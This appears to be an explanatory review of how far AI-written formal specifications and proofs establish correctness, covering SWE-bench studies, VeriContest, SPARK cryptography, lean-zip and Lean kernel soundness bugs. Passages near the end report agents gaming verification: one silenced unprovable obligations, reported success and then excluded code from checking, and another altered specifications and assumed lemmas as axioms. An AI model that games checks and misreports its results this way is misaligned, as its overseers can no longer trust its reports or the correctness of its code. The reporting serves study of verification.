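In scikit-learn 26194, the issue reports that a function returns a probability threshold above 1 and suggests limiting thresholds to 1. The developers instead set the first threshold to infinity, and the hidden tests require this. The issue doesn't mention infinity, and an agent that followed its suggestion would fail the tests. A correct specification would have to include the infinite threshold, which is almost the whole fix.

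The leakage gate should prevent this, but a specification that left out infinity would also accept solutions that fail the tests. Ma and colleagues made documented exceptions for such cases in 17 specifications for Nagini, 37 for Velvet and 11 for Lean, so they describe the scores with a given specification as an upper bound.

Even a specification that doesn't reveal how to write the fix can give the agent an advantage, because the agent can learn from it which of several reasonable behaviours the tests will accept. The 95% is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 can usually write the code once someone has decided exactly what it should do, but it doesn't show how well the agent would do if a user wrote the specification from the issue alone.

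### How many test-passing patches did the audit reject?

Ma and colleagues also looked for errors in the patches that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with no help. A language model received the issue, the hidden tests, the correct specification and a copy of the repository with the agent's patch, and searched for an input on which the patch broke the specification. A program then re-ran each supposed counterexample, which counted only if the agent's patch failed it and the reference fix passed. If the search was inconclusive, the patch still counted as passing.

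The share of tasks with a successful patch fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues write that the audit overturned 26.8% of the patches that passed every test, or about a quarter. But 26.8 is a difference in percentage points over all 500 tasks. The number of successful patches fell from 425 to 291, so the audit rejected

134 / 425 = 31.5%

of the test-passing patches, or nearly a third.

Even the corrected figure isn't an error rate, because the specifications come partly from the reference fixes and can include choices that the issues leave open. PatchDiff flagged a similar share of patches (29.6%), but Wang and colleagues could not determine whether most of the flagged patches they inspected were correct. TestJack, which defines a wrong patch more narrowly, rejected only 7.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's patches. The agents differ, but the narrower definition could easily explain much of the gap.

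Ma and colleagues also describe the audit inconsistently. They list it among their completed runs, but elsewhere in the appendix they write that they hadn't run it on the unaided patches. The 58.2% needs a clearer explanation before anyone relies on the exact number.

### Does the specification have to be formal?

A precise description might help an agent even if no computer can check it. To test this, Ma and colleagues wrote a fourth specification for each task in structured English, using a format known as EARS. A typical requirement has the form "when this happens, the system shall do that". They then compared these documents with the formal specifications:

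| Specification | Passed hidden tests | Passed the stricter check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formal (mean of three verifiers) | 95.1% | 94.2% | Proof, then judges compare it with the patch |
| Correct, structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% | Search for counterexamples |
| Agent's own, formal (mean of three verifiers) | 84.8% | 84.7% | Proof, then judges compare it with the patch |
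| Agent's own, structured English | 84.2% | 57.2% | Search for counterexamples |

The stricter check lowered the score by 0.9 points for correct formal specifications and by 17.8 points for correct English ones. Ma and colleagues conclude from this that only formal specifications close the gap left by incomplete tests.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion because the two groups were checked differently. A language model searched for inputs that broke the patches based on English specifications, but it didn't do the same for any patch with an accepted proof. The proofs rule out violations in the formal code, but the Python patches only had to pass the hidden tests and satisfy judges who read them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the results don't show that English is a weaker way to define behaviour.

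A small drop in score can be misleading when agents write their own specifications. Requiring a proof lowered the score by only 0.1 points, but a later audit rejected about half of the specifications behind the successful patches.

One comparison does use the same check. After the search for counterexamples, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58.2% with no help and 80.0% with a correct English specification, though some of this 21.8-point gain came from revealing the location. On the hidden tests alone, agents with English specifications did at least as well as those with formal ones. Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing the required behaviour, whether or not a verifier can check it. To measure what proof adds, researchers would have to run the same search on the patches with accepted proofs.

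### What is wrong with the specifications that agents write?

In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a specification from the issue and repository, along with formal code that satisfied it. It didn't have to submit a patch. Three language models then judged each specification on five properties:

- **Sound axioms:** the assumptions are true of the real functions and don't include the fix.
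- **Admissibility:** the preconditions allow every input that the fixed code should handle.
- **Soundness:** correct code can satisfy the specification.
- **Completeness:** faulty code can't satisfy it.
- **Faithfulness:** it covers all the behaviour that the issue requires.

A specification passed only if a majority of judges accepted all five. Many failed, mostly on faithfulness:

| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
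|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Failed on sound axioms | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Failed on admissibility | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Failed on soundness | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Failed on completeness | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Failed on faithfulness | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |

The agent had more trouble writing good specifications than proving that its code met them. In each of four repeated runs with Nagini, it proved that its code satisfied its own specification on at least 499 of the 500 tasks. But its specifications passed the audit in all four runs on only 118 tasks, in only some runs on 243, and in none on 139. At least one of the four specifications passed on 72.2% of tasks, so several attempts could help if there were a reliable way to choose among them.

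Some of the failures may reflect disagreement about what the issue required. In one of these runs, the agent wrote a specification for Django 16667 that required a fallback for enormous years but didn't say which text to return. All three judges rejected it as unfaithful because it left out "0-0-0". The judges could see the reference fix and the names of the hidden tests, which the agent couldn't. Ma and colleagues told them not to require a match with the reference fix, but the missing detail came from that fix, not from the issue. The published figures don't show how often this happened.

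### Better specifications go with better patches

Ma and colleagues ran a similar audit on the specifications that agents had written alongside their patches. Averaged over the three verifiers, the judges rejected 92.3% of specifications from unresolved tasks and 50.5% of those from resolved tasks. For Nagini, with results from four runs, one can also look at the link in the other direction:

| The agent's own specification | Tasks unresolved |
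|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 2.1% |
| Failed the audit | 22.3% |

The odds that a task remained unresolved were about 13.5 times as high when its specification failed the audit as when it passed (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 22.9). Faithfulness and soundness account for most of this association.

Better specifications would not necessarily produce better patches. In roughly three quarters of the Nagini runs that required both a specification and a patch, the agent edited the repository before the verifier had accepted its formal code. In a successful run on Django 11179, for instance, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the correct one-line fix before calling the verifier three times. The two errors it received were about Nagini's rules for reading variables, not about Django. If an agent misunderstands the issue, the same misunderstanding could also spoil the patch and the specification.

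The reference fix may also account for part of the link between audit results and hidden test results. Ma and colleagues say the second audit used the same procedure as the first, in which the judges saw the reference fix, but elsewhere they list only the specification, the issue and a prover as what the judges saw in the second. If the judges did see the fix, they could reject a specification for leaving out the same detail whose absence made the patch fail its hidden tests. Still, a specification that passes such an audit is a useful sign that the agent understood what the tests require. A failed audit is much less informative, because 77.7% of the patches whose Nagini specifications failed the audit still passed the hidden tests.

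### Larger tasks in SWE-bench Pro

Ma and colleagues also applied BenchProofer to the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The reference fixes there add or change an average of nine functions and 146 lines, compared with two functions and 14 lines in SWE-bench Verified. BenchProofer produced specifications and proofs that passed every gate with all three verifiers for 242 tasks (91%).

Two of the other 24 tasks worked with some verifiers but not all. The remaining 22 failed with every verifier because the specifications describe only the values that code computes, and the hidden tests check something else. Sixteen of the 22 mainly rename or move code. For one task in Open Library, a web catalogue of books, the test checks only that Python can import the code from its new location. The old and new code compute the same values, so any specification of those values would accept both. Of the other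 six, two change how other code has to call a function, two change how the program stores data internally, and two change effects other than computed values, such as how the program handles files or processes.

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on the 242 successful tasks than on Verified:

| | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 85.0% | 61.2% |
| No help, after the search for counterexamples | 58.2% | 17.4% |
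| Agent's own formal specification | 83.8–85.6% | 49.2–50.8% |
| Location of the fix | 88.2% | 61.2% |
| Correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 55.8–59.9% |
| Correct English specification | 97.8% | 73.1% |
| Agent's specification passed the five-part audit | 46.0–61.4% | 31.0–49.2% |

The search for counterexamples rejected about 106 (72%) of the 148 patches that passed the tests. TestJack rejected 29.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing patches on Pro. Both results suggest that Pro's tests are weak, but the gap between them is another reason not to assume every rejected patch is wrong.

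Asking the agent to write its own formal specification lowered its score by more than ten points, and giving it a correct one didn't help. Ma and colleagues suggest that a formal specification draws the agent's attention to a small part of a large change. Their specifications for Nagini describe an average of 1.22 functions per task, although the fixes change about nine. Many of those changes are routine edits in places that use the new code, but a patch must get them right to pass the hidden tests. Some of the supposedly correct specifications may also leave out behaviour that the tests check, which is the fault the judges found most often in the agents' own specifications.

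The English specifications did raise the score, by 11.9 points compared with no help. They often include existing behaviour that the fix must preserve, because adding a sentence is much easier than adding another function to a proof. This may explain their advantage on larger tasks, although Ma and colleagues didn't compare formal and English specifications with identical content.

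## How can one tell whether a specification says what was asked for?

In Ma and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 often proved its code correct against specifications that left out required behaviour. Even a useless program can satisfy a weak enough specification.

### A sorting task and the empty list

One of the Lean tasks from Bursuc and colleagues asks for a program that sorts a list of integers and removes duplicates. Given [5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123], it should return [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]. A language model wrote a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof that it met the specification.

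Write L for the input and R for the result. The specification has two conditions:

- For every number x, x is in R if and only if x is in L and occurs exactly once in R.
- R is in ascending order.

An empty R satisfies the first condition, even though that condition appears to require R to contain every number in L once. When R is empty, "x is in R" and "x occurs exactly once in R" are both false for every x, so the two sides of the "if and only if" agree and the condition is true. An empty list also counts as sorted.

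The same thing happens with any number that R leaves out, so the condition never requires R to contain any particular number. It requires only that the numbers in R come from L and occur once each. The specification should also require every number in L to be in R. The example input contains six different numbers, so the specification accepts 2⁶ = 64 results, one for each choice of which numbers to keep, and only the result that keeps all six is right.

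The task's file includes the example above as a test in a comment, and the empty list would have failed that test. Bursuc and colleagues read five successful solutions for each language and source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from a different language, so in roughly a quarter of the sample the model had solved a different task from the intended one. One specification for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers, fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of that length would satisfy it.

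Correct code can have a nearly empty specification too. LeetCode problem 34 asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution by Claude Opus 4.7 that searches the list correctly but has only one postcondition, that the result has two entries. The program passes every test and the verifier accepts it, but the proof doesn't show that the two entries are the correct positions.

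### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single verification rate combines the answers to three questions:

- Did the verifier accept the program?
- Does the proof refer to the specification?
- Does the specification match the request?

To show that the answers can differ, they had Claude Opus 4.7 solve Python problems with a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula had proposed in 2025. The model writes a program in Dafny and repairs it if the verifier finds errors, and Dafny's compiler then turns it into Python. The model made ten attempts at each problem in HumanEval and two collections of harder problems:

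| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postconditions name a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About 95% of the "verified" HumanEval programs had no postcondition. Dafny proved that they would finish and wouldn't read past the end of a list, but not that their answers were right. On the larger set of tests from EvalPlus, 370 of the 1,640 attempts failed. Dafny had rejected only 15 attempts, so at least 355 of the programs it accepted (22%) failed the tests.

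The 1.9% is less informative than the 5.3% because it comes from a check that looks only at names. Vempaty and colleagues searched each postcondition for the name of a predicate or function from a separate specification file. The Dafny method for the maximum of a list would fail this check because both of its postconditions are written out in the method itself. A postcondition that named a predicate defined as always true would pass.

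The instructions also partly explain the low rates. The example in the prompt has no postcondition, only some expected outputs that Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues accept that the metric is at fault, not the method they reproduced. The experiment is very good evidence that we can sometimes learn almost nothing about correctness from an acceptance rate, but it doesn't show that agents write empty specifications when asked for complete ones.

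Vempaty and colleagues then tested VCG, their own product, in which seven agents plan, specify, write and prove a program. VCG rejects any component that fails the name check, so all its verified programs pass it. They ran it on two sets of Rust problems, again with ten attempts at each:

| | MBPP-Rust | LeetCode problems from VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
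| Verified but failed the hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

If Dafny, its translation into Rust and the tests are all sound, a verified program can give a wrong answer only if its specification allows that answer. But a program can also fail because it is too slow or because the code connecting it to the tests is faulty, and Vempaty and colleagues don't separate these causes. In Breen and colleagues' similar experiment with AxDafny, every verified program that failed had run out of time or memory. The 11% to 15% therefore can't be read as the share of wrong specifications.

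Code can also work even when its specification is bad. Of the 1,316 verified LeetCode programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) had specifications that also passed VeriContest's checks. Some of the other 781 specifications may be harmless, because the checks reject any precondition that differs from the reference, even one that only allows more inputs. Still, hidden tests probably miss many weak specifications, since they run only the code.

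### Running a postcondition on right and wrong answers

A proof takes the specification as given. Tests can check the specification, but they have to be run on it rather than on the program. These tests still cover only sample inputs, though this matters less for a specification than for code. In the sorting task, any non-empty list exposes the missing condition, and once someone adds that condition, a proof covers every list. Sample inputs may still miss an error in the specification that appears only in a rare case, such as the database password of 0 in Django 10973.

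VeriContest contains 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, each with a specification and proof in Verus and a Rust solution that the contest site accepted. To check the specifications, Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe, a tool that turns a postcondition Q into an ordinary program. The program takes an input x and a proposed output, and reports whether Q is true of them. A condition on every position in a list, for example, becomes a loop over the list. For a right output y and a wrong output y′, a good postcondition should give

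Q(x, y) = true and Q(x, y′) = false.

A specification is too strong if it rejects a correct output and too weak if it accepts an incorrect one. For example, a sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order is too weak, because it accepts an empty list even when the input has elements.

Right outputs come from the accepted solution. Xie and colleagues produced wrong ones partly by mutating that solution. A language model wrote five subtly faulty versions of each program, and the researchers kept those that passed some but not all of the tests. A conventional mutation tool made further small changes. A script also altered right outputs directly, for instance by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list. The median problem has about 270 right outputs and 2,610 wrong ones.

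Post2Exe could convert 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and 60 of those (7.0%) accepted a wrong output. A coding agent had drafted most of the specifications, but experts had already reviewed them. The specification for LeetCode 34 covered results of −1 ("not found") and results of 0 or more, but didn't rule out other negative numbers. The answer [−9, −8] therefore satisfied it if the number was in the list.

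Two experts read each of the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe couldn't convert and found another 13 that were too weak. In LeetCode 1276, a program has to work out how many burgers of each of two sizes would use up a given number of tomato and cheese slices, or return an empty list if no combination works. The specification allowed a result with two entries only when a combination existed, but didn't require two entries in that case. As in the sorting task, a program could satisfy the specification by always returning the empty list. The experts disagreed at first about whether this specification was faulty. Across all stages of review, they and the tool found 132 specifications (13.1%) that needed correction.

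Post2Exe works least well where specifications are hardest to read. It failed to convert 5.3% of the postconditions for easy LeetCode problems and 18.0% of those for hard ones, often because a condition covered infinitely many values. It also needs a correct program to produce the right outputs, which an agent writing new code doesn't have. A postcondition that rejects 2,610 wrong outputs may still accept another wrong one.

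The proofs for these problems have since become much easier to obtain. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable Verus proof on its first attempt for 13.82% of the problems. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues later translated the code and specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems with repeated attempts (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). On problems like these, an error is now more likely to be in the specification.

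Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate the specifications before translating them, and they tested the new versions on VeriContest's right and wrong outputs. The tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 specifications. For 169 others, the tests couldn't finish, so an agent compared each one with the Verus original. Another 178 had conditions that the tests couldn't enumerate or had no tests at all, and the agent reviewed only 40 of these. It found no errors, but if 5% of the 178 had been wrong, a sample of 40 would still miss them all about one time in ten. The reviews compared the new specifications only with the originals, so they would not reveal a mistake in the originals themselves.

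It is harder to judge how well models write such specifications themselves. GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that passed Xie and colleagues' checks for 57.16% of the problems, compared with 97.51% for code. But 72.3% of its failures were syntax errors, and about 83% of the specifications that Verus could parse passed. Unfamiliar syntax therefore seems to have been a bigger obstacle than understanding the problem.

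*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a verifier for C and other languages. The researchers manually reviewed the models' output for 303 C functions. The preconditions and postconditions kept the intended behaviour in 92% of cases, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. Most errors came from the models' poor knowledge of the verifier. The 92% figure somewhat overstates the models' ability, because some inputs already included formal conditions that the model only had to preserve.

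### Mutants can give false reassurance

Ma and colleagues used mutants differently in SWE-Proof, by checking whether the verifier rejected them. A rejection does not necessarily show that the specification rules out the error, because the mutant may have violated a loop invariant instead. Suppose the specification for the maximum of a list required only that the result be an element of the list. Changing `a[i] > m` to `a[i] < m` makes the method return the minimum, which this specification allows. Dafny would still reject the mutant, because the loop invariant from the original proof requires m to be the largest element so far.

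Running the mutant avoids this problem. On the list [3, 1, 2] it returns 1. The weak postcondition is true of that answer, so the postcondition needs another condition. Post2Exe works this way, so it doesn't depend on how the proof was written.

Mutants also tend to resemble the original program, so a specification that rejects every faulty mutant may still accept an incorrect program that differs more from the original.

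### Proving a test from the specification alone

When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier uses only the called method's preconditions and postconditions, not its code. Faria, Trigo and colleagues used this rule to test specifications in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026). A test method calls the program on a particular input and asserts what the result should be. Dafny tries to prove the assertion instead of running the test, and it can succeed only if the postcondition guarantees the result.

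Let x be the test's input and y the only right output. Dafny has to prove that

for every z, if Q(x, z) is true, then z = y.

This is stronger than running Q on a list of wrong outputs, because it rules out every wrong output for that input at once. In the sorting task, the assertion that the result is [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123] would fail because the specification allows 63 other results, and it would fail even if nobody had thought to test the empty list.

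Faria and colleagues collected 110 small Dafny programs, removed their specifications and proofs, and had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 restore them. The models received the code, a comment describing the task, and the tests. Within eight attempts, they produced specifications and proofs that passed both the verifier and the tests for 108 programs. The researchers also studied 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. In seven, Dafny could verify the program's code, but the tests failed because the postconditions were missing or too weak, so these attempts would have counted as successes without the tests.

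Of the 110 specifications, 106 were logically equivalent to ones written by experts. In the other four, the models had followed the code more closely than the comment. One task, for example, was to find any position of a value in an array. The code happens to find the first position, and the model made that a requirement. The ordinary tests didn't catch this, because an overly strong postcondition can still prove a true assertion.

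To catch such errors, Faria and colleagues added assertions that Dafny should fail to prove. The array [3, 2, 1, 3] has 3 at positions 0 and 3, so a specification that allows either position can't guarantee position 0. If Dafny proves that the result is 0, the specification is too strong. A call with an illegal input should also fail, and if it doesn't, the precondition is too weak. When Claude Opus 4.5 received the results of these extra tests, it corrected all four specifications.

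A failed test doesn't always mean a bad specification, because the verifier may simply have lacked a hint. More than half of the programs required extra hints, many of them in the tests. The programs average only 23 lines, and their code was already correct. If a model copied its specification from faulty code, a test would reveal the error only if the expected result came from someone who knew what the program should do.

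### Comparing two readings of the same text

When the right answer isn't known, one can ask two agents to interpret the same request and see whether they agree. Maji tried this in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) on 96 descriptions of who may take part in a clinical trial. One agent turned the numerical conditions, such as age limits, into a Dafny predicate. The other read the same text and wrote a method that decides whether a patient is eligible. This second agent saw the names and types of the predicate's variables but not its thresholds. Dafny then tried to prove that the method and the predicate give the same answer for every patient.

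If the proof failed, a program compared the two sets of conditions. The agents might contradict each other, for instance by setting different age limits, or one might have missed a condition that the other included. Maji tried four pairings of OpenAI models:

| Model writing the predicate | Model writing the method | Agreed | One missed a condition | Contradicted each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
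| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Even two copies of the same model disagreed on about 40% of the documents. They agreed on 79% of those with up to three conditions but on only 15% of those with eight or more. Some of this disagreement comes from the design, because Maji instructed one agent to read the text literally and the other to infer what the doctors intended. Swapping two models also swapped their instructions, so the fall from 53.0% to 14.3% can't be attributed to the models alone. Each agent had only one attempt, and most of the models are small or old.

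Agreement between agents is weak evidence of correctness if they aren't independent. In an earlier version, Maji gave both agents the same list of conditions, already extracted from the text. The proof succeeded at the first attempt on 50 of 52 documents, but any mistake in the list would have appeared in both the predicate and the method. The verifier rejected every mutated version of the specification, which showed that the thresholds affected the result but not whether they were right.

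In the final version, one agent's method called the other agent's predicate and returned its answer, so the two were bound to match. Maji's program found this by searching for the predicate's name, and removing the case lowered the agreement in that pairing from 14.3% to 13.2%. Vempaty and colleagues treat a reference to the specification's predicate as a good sign when it appears in the postcondition, but the same reference in the code itself can make a proof worthless.

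Nobody labelled the documents with the right conditions, so the study can't show how often the agents were right when they agreed, or which was right when they didn't. A contradiction is still useful because it can point to a specific patient the two agents would treat differently. If one agent wrote "over 18" and the other "18 or over", the person who made the request only has to decide whether someone aged exactly 18 may take part.

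## What faults remain in programs that have been proved correct?

A program can satisfy a good specification and still fail when it runs. The specification may cover only part of the program, or leave out a property such as speed. A proof also applies to the running program only if all the software it depends on, called the trusted base, is correct. The verifier has to check the proof correctly, the compiler has to translate the program faithfully, and in many languages a runtime, the support code that manages memory and reads files, has to work properly.

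### Security software with 49,280 obligations

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software from the German company secunet. Coding agents, first GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and verified nearly all of it in SPARK, the subset of Ada that the verifier GNATprove can check. The collection has 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations. A person wrote the code for one module, a hash map, so the agents' share is about 75,900 lines and 44,241 obligations.

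These totals include two different kinds of proof. A proof of functional correctness shows that the code computes the right result. Here it usually compares the code with a ghost model, a mathematical version of the function that exists only for the proof. A proof of the absence of run-time errors shows only that the code never makes errors such as reading past the end of an array, overflowing a number or using a variable before setting it.

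| Modules | What GNATprove established |
|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 (hashing), AES (encryption), X25519 (key exchange) | Right result |
| Hash map written by a person | Right result |
| Certificate authority | Right result when reading certificates and web requests, otherwise no run-time errors |
| LMS/HSS (signatures) | No run-time errors, and the first signature from a new key passes verification |
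| ML-KEM, FrodoKEM, ML-DSA, XMSS (other post-quantum schemes) | No run-time errors |
| SSH, TLS 1.3, IKEv2 (network protocols), Matrix chat client | No run-time errors |

The mathematics of the hashing, AES and X25519 modules was simple enough to model. For the network protocols and most of the post-quantum schemes, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, GNATprove would accept code that computes the wrong result, as long as it causes no run-time error.

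### Wrong keys and a wrong encoder

That happened with SSH, the protocol people use to log in to remote computers. After two computers agree on a secret K, each derives several encryption keys by hashing four values joined together. H is a hash of the handshake, X is a letter that makes each key different, and s identifies the session. The SSH standard requires

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ s),

where ‖ joins two values. The agent's code computed

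HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ s).

Swapping two values causes no run-time error, so GNATprove proved every obligation. The handshake also appeared to work, because it depends on H, not on the derived keys. The program's first exchange of an encrypted packet with OpenSSH, a separate and widely used implementation, revealed the error. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have missed it, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

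FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key, comes in several sizes. Its encoder packs the bits of a message into numbers called coefficients. The agent's encoder always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest size. Known-answer tests compare a program's output with published results for fixed inputs. The encoder passed them at the smallest size, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the error.

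Philipp describes the FrodoKEM fault as a correct proof of a wrong specification, and concludes that proof could not have caught either fault. But neither module specified the result it should compute. If the SSH module had included the right formula as a postcondition, the proof would have failed. The two cases show that the absence of run-time errors does little to establish correctness, but they are much weaker evidence about the limits of functional proofs. An agent could still have put its own misreading into the postcondition. To prevent this, Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside the text.

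### Timing leaks

Suppose a program compares an entered code with a secret one, one byte at a time, and stops at the first wrong byte. It always gives the right answer, so it satisfies a specification that covers only which codes to accept. But it takes slightly longer when the first few bytes are right, and an attacker who can measure the difference may be able to work out the secret code byte by byte.

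The functional proofs in secunet's collection don't cover timing leaks, so Philipp added two tools that the agent's code had to pass. TIMECOP looks for branches and memory accesses that depend on secret data, and dudect checks measured running times for statistical differences. Philipp reports these checks for AES, X25519, Ed25519, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, but not for ML-DSA, which also uses secret keys. The report doesn't describe any particular leak that the tools caught, and the tools could miss a leak that their runs didn't trigger.

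A proof can cover timing if the specification describes the program in enough detail. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues for such proofs in his essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). The specification would have to state that no branch or memory access depends on a secret, so it must be written in a language that can describe memory layout and other details of the hardware.

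### Obligations that the agent silenced

While working on ML-KEM, the agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it silenced them and reported success, which a human reviewer noticed. Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's instructions, but the agent then excluded code from verification in many places. An automatic ban on exclusions wouldn't work, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside SPARK. The only protections are therefore the written rule and human review.

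*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes similar behaviour from an agent that built a small logic solver in the proof assistant Rocq. The agent altered specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms instead of proving them. It once duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a rewritten version was correct. Spiwack recommends keeping the important theorem statements apart from the long proofs, so that a reader notices if a statement changes.

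### lean-zip: a proved compression library

Kim Morrison works at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit organisation that develops Lean. In an experiment that de Moura recounts, Morrison had Claude rewrite zlib, a very widely used compression library, in Lean. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it. The main theorem covers every sequence of bytes d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (about one gigabyte) and every compression level ℓ:

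decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d.

The proof shows that if you compress data and then decompress it, you get the same data back, up to a size limit. The limit comes from a cap on the number of steps that Claude used to complete the proof, not from the zlib format. A June 2026 talk by Lean (2026) presented a later version in which the caller chooses the limit.

Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this equation, so proving it doesn't show that the compressed data is any smaller or that other programs can read it. The zlib tests provide some evidence that other programs can. The equation also doesn't cover data that `compress` didn't produce, such as a damaged file or one made by an attacker.

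*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post by the blogger kirancodes, describes an attempt to break lean-zip with such files. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up early on code it knew had been proved correct, then had Claude search for faults. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, and their 105.8 million runs led to two bugs.

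The first fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved any theorems. An archive records the size of each file inside it, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking it against the archive's real size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, because it needs 24 for its own records. It does the addition with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. For the largest possible n, the result is

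24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23.

The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but may read far more from the file, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was awaiting approval when kirancodes wrote about it. If the archive reader had checked for impossible sizes, the crafted archives would not have triggered either bug in lean-zip.

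### Did the proved code hold up?

Defenders of verification reply that neither bug was in the code the proofs cover. kirancodes agrees, despite the title of the post, and calls the absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code the more remarkable result. The reply is correct on this narrow point, because a crash in an unproved archive reader is no evidence against a theorem about compression.

But the fuzzing is also weak evidence that the proofs made lean-zip more reliable. Claude's tools looked for crashes and memory errors, while the main theorem is about whether the data comes back unchanged. Lean is designed to prevent most memory errors even in ordinary programs without proofs, and the unproved archive reader had no memory error in its own Lean code. To see what the proofs added, someone would have to check lean-zip's output as well, and run the same tests on an unproved Lean version.

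kirancodes also points to a 2011 study of C compilers by Yang and colleagues. They found bugs in the unproved front end of CompCert, a largely verified compiler, but none in its proved optimisation stages. That supports the defenders better, because the study compared the results of compiled programs and could detect wrong answers as well as crashes.

### False theorems that Lean accepted

The runtime bug could make a program misbehave even if every theorem about it was true. A fault in Lean's kernel can be worse, because it may be a soundness bug, which lets Lean accept a false theorem. A proof of a single contradiction, such as 0 = 1, makes it possible to prove anything, including that a faulty program meets its specification.

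On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. It left no step unproved, and Lean accepted it. The Lean project's postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the error to how the kernel handles nested data types, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds a simpler helper type for these. If a parameter didn't appear in any of the type's fields, the helper type omitted it and the kernel never checked it. A proof could therefore include an invalid expression in that parameter and derive a contradiction from it.

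Someone writing ordinary Lean would be very unlikely to trigger this by accident, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the same expression. Kumar's proof bypassed that stage with a program that sends the data type directly to the kernel.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July as issue 14576. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. The corrected release came out the same day, according to notes from Lean (2026). The notes also say that a malicious proof could have used the bug to prove any theorem. This would have worked even under comparator, the tool the project recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

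Brossard (2026) warns in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that a malicious package could have passed false proofs on to the projects that used it, and that any organisation that relied on Lean to certify security products or aircraft software would have to recheck its proofs. Brossard doesn't name a certified program with a false proof.

Issue 14576 was one of several. Lean (2026) had fixed another soundness bug six days earlier, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Notes that Lean (2026) published on 10 August list these two and three more, and two of the five could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external kernel. On 21 August, Lean (2026) announced further fixes, including one for a bug that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. Some of these faults also show how much an independent kernel helps. The most widely used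 one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust:

| Fault in the official kernel or runtime | Fix released | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter in nested data types (issue 14576) | 28 July | Current version unaffected, but an older one accepted Kumar's proof |
| Result of a comparison depended on earlier comparisons | 21 August | Rejected both known false proofs |
| Faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | 21 August | Accepted the false proof |
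| Overflow of a 32-bit counter in the runtime | 21 August | Unaffected |

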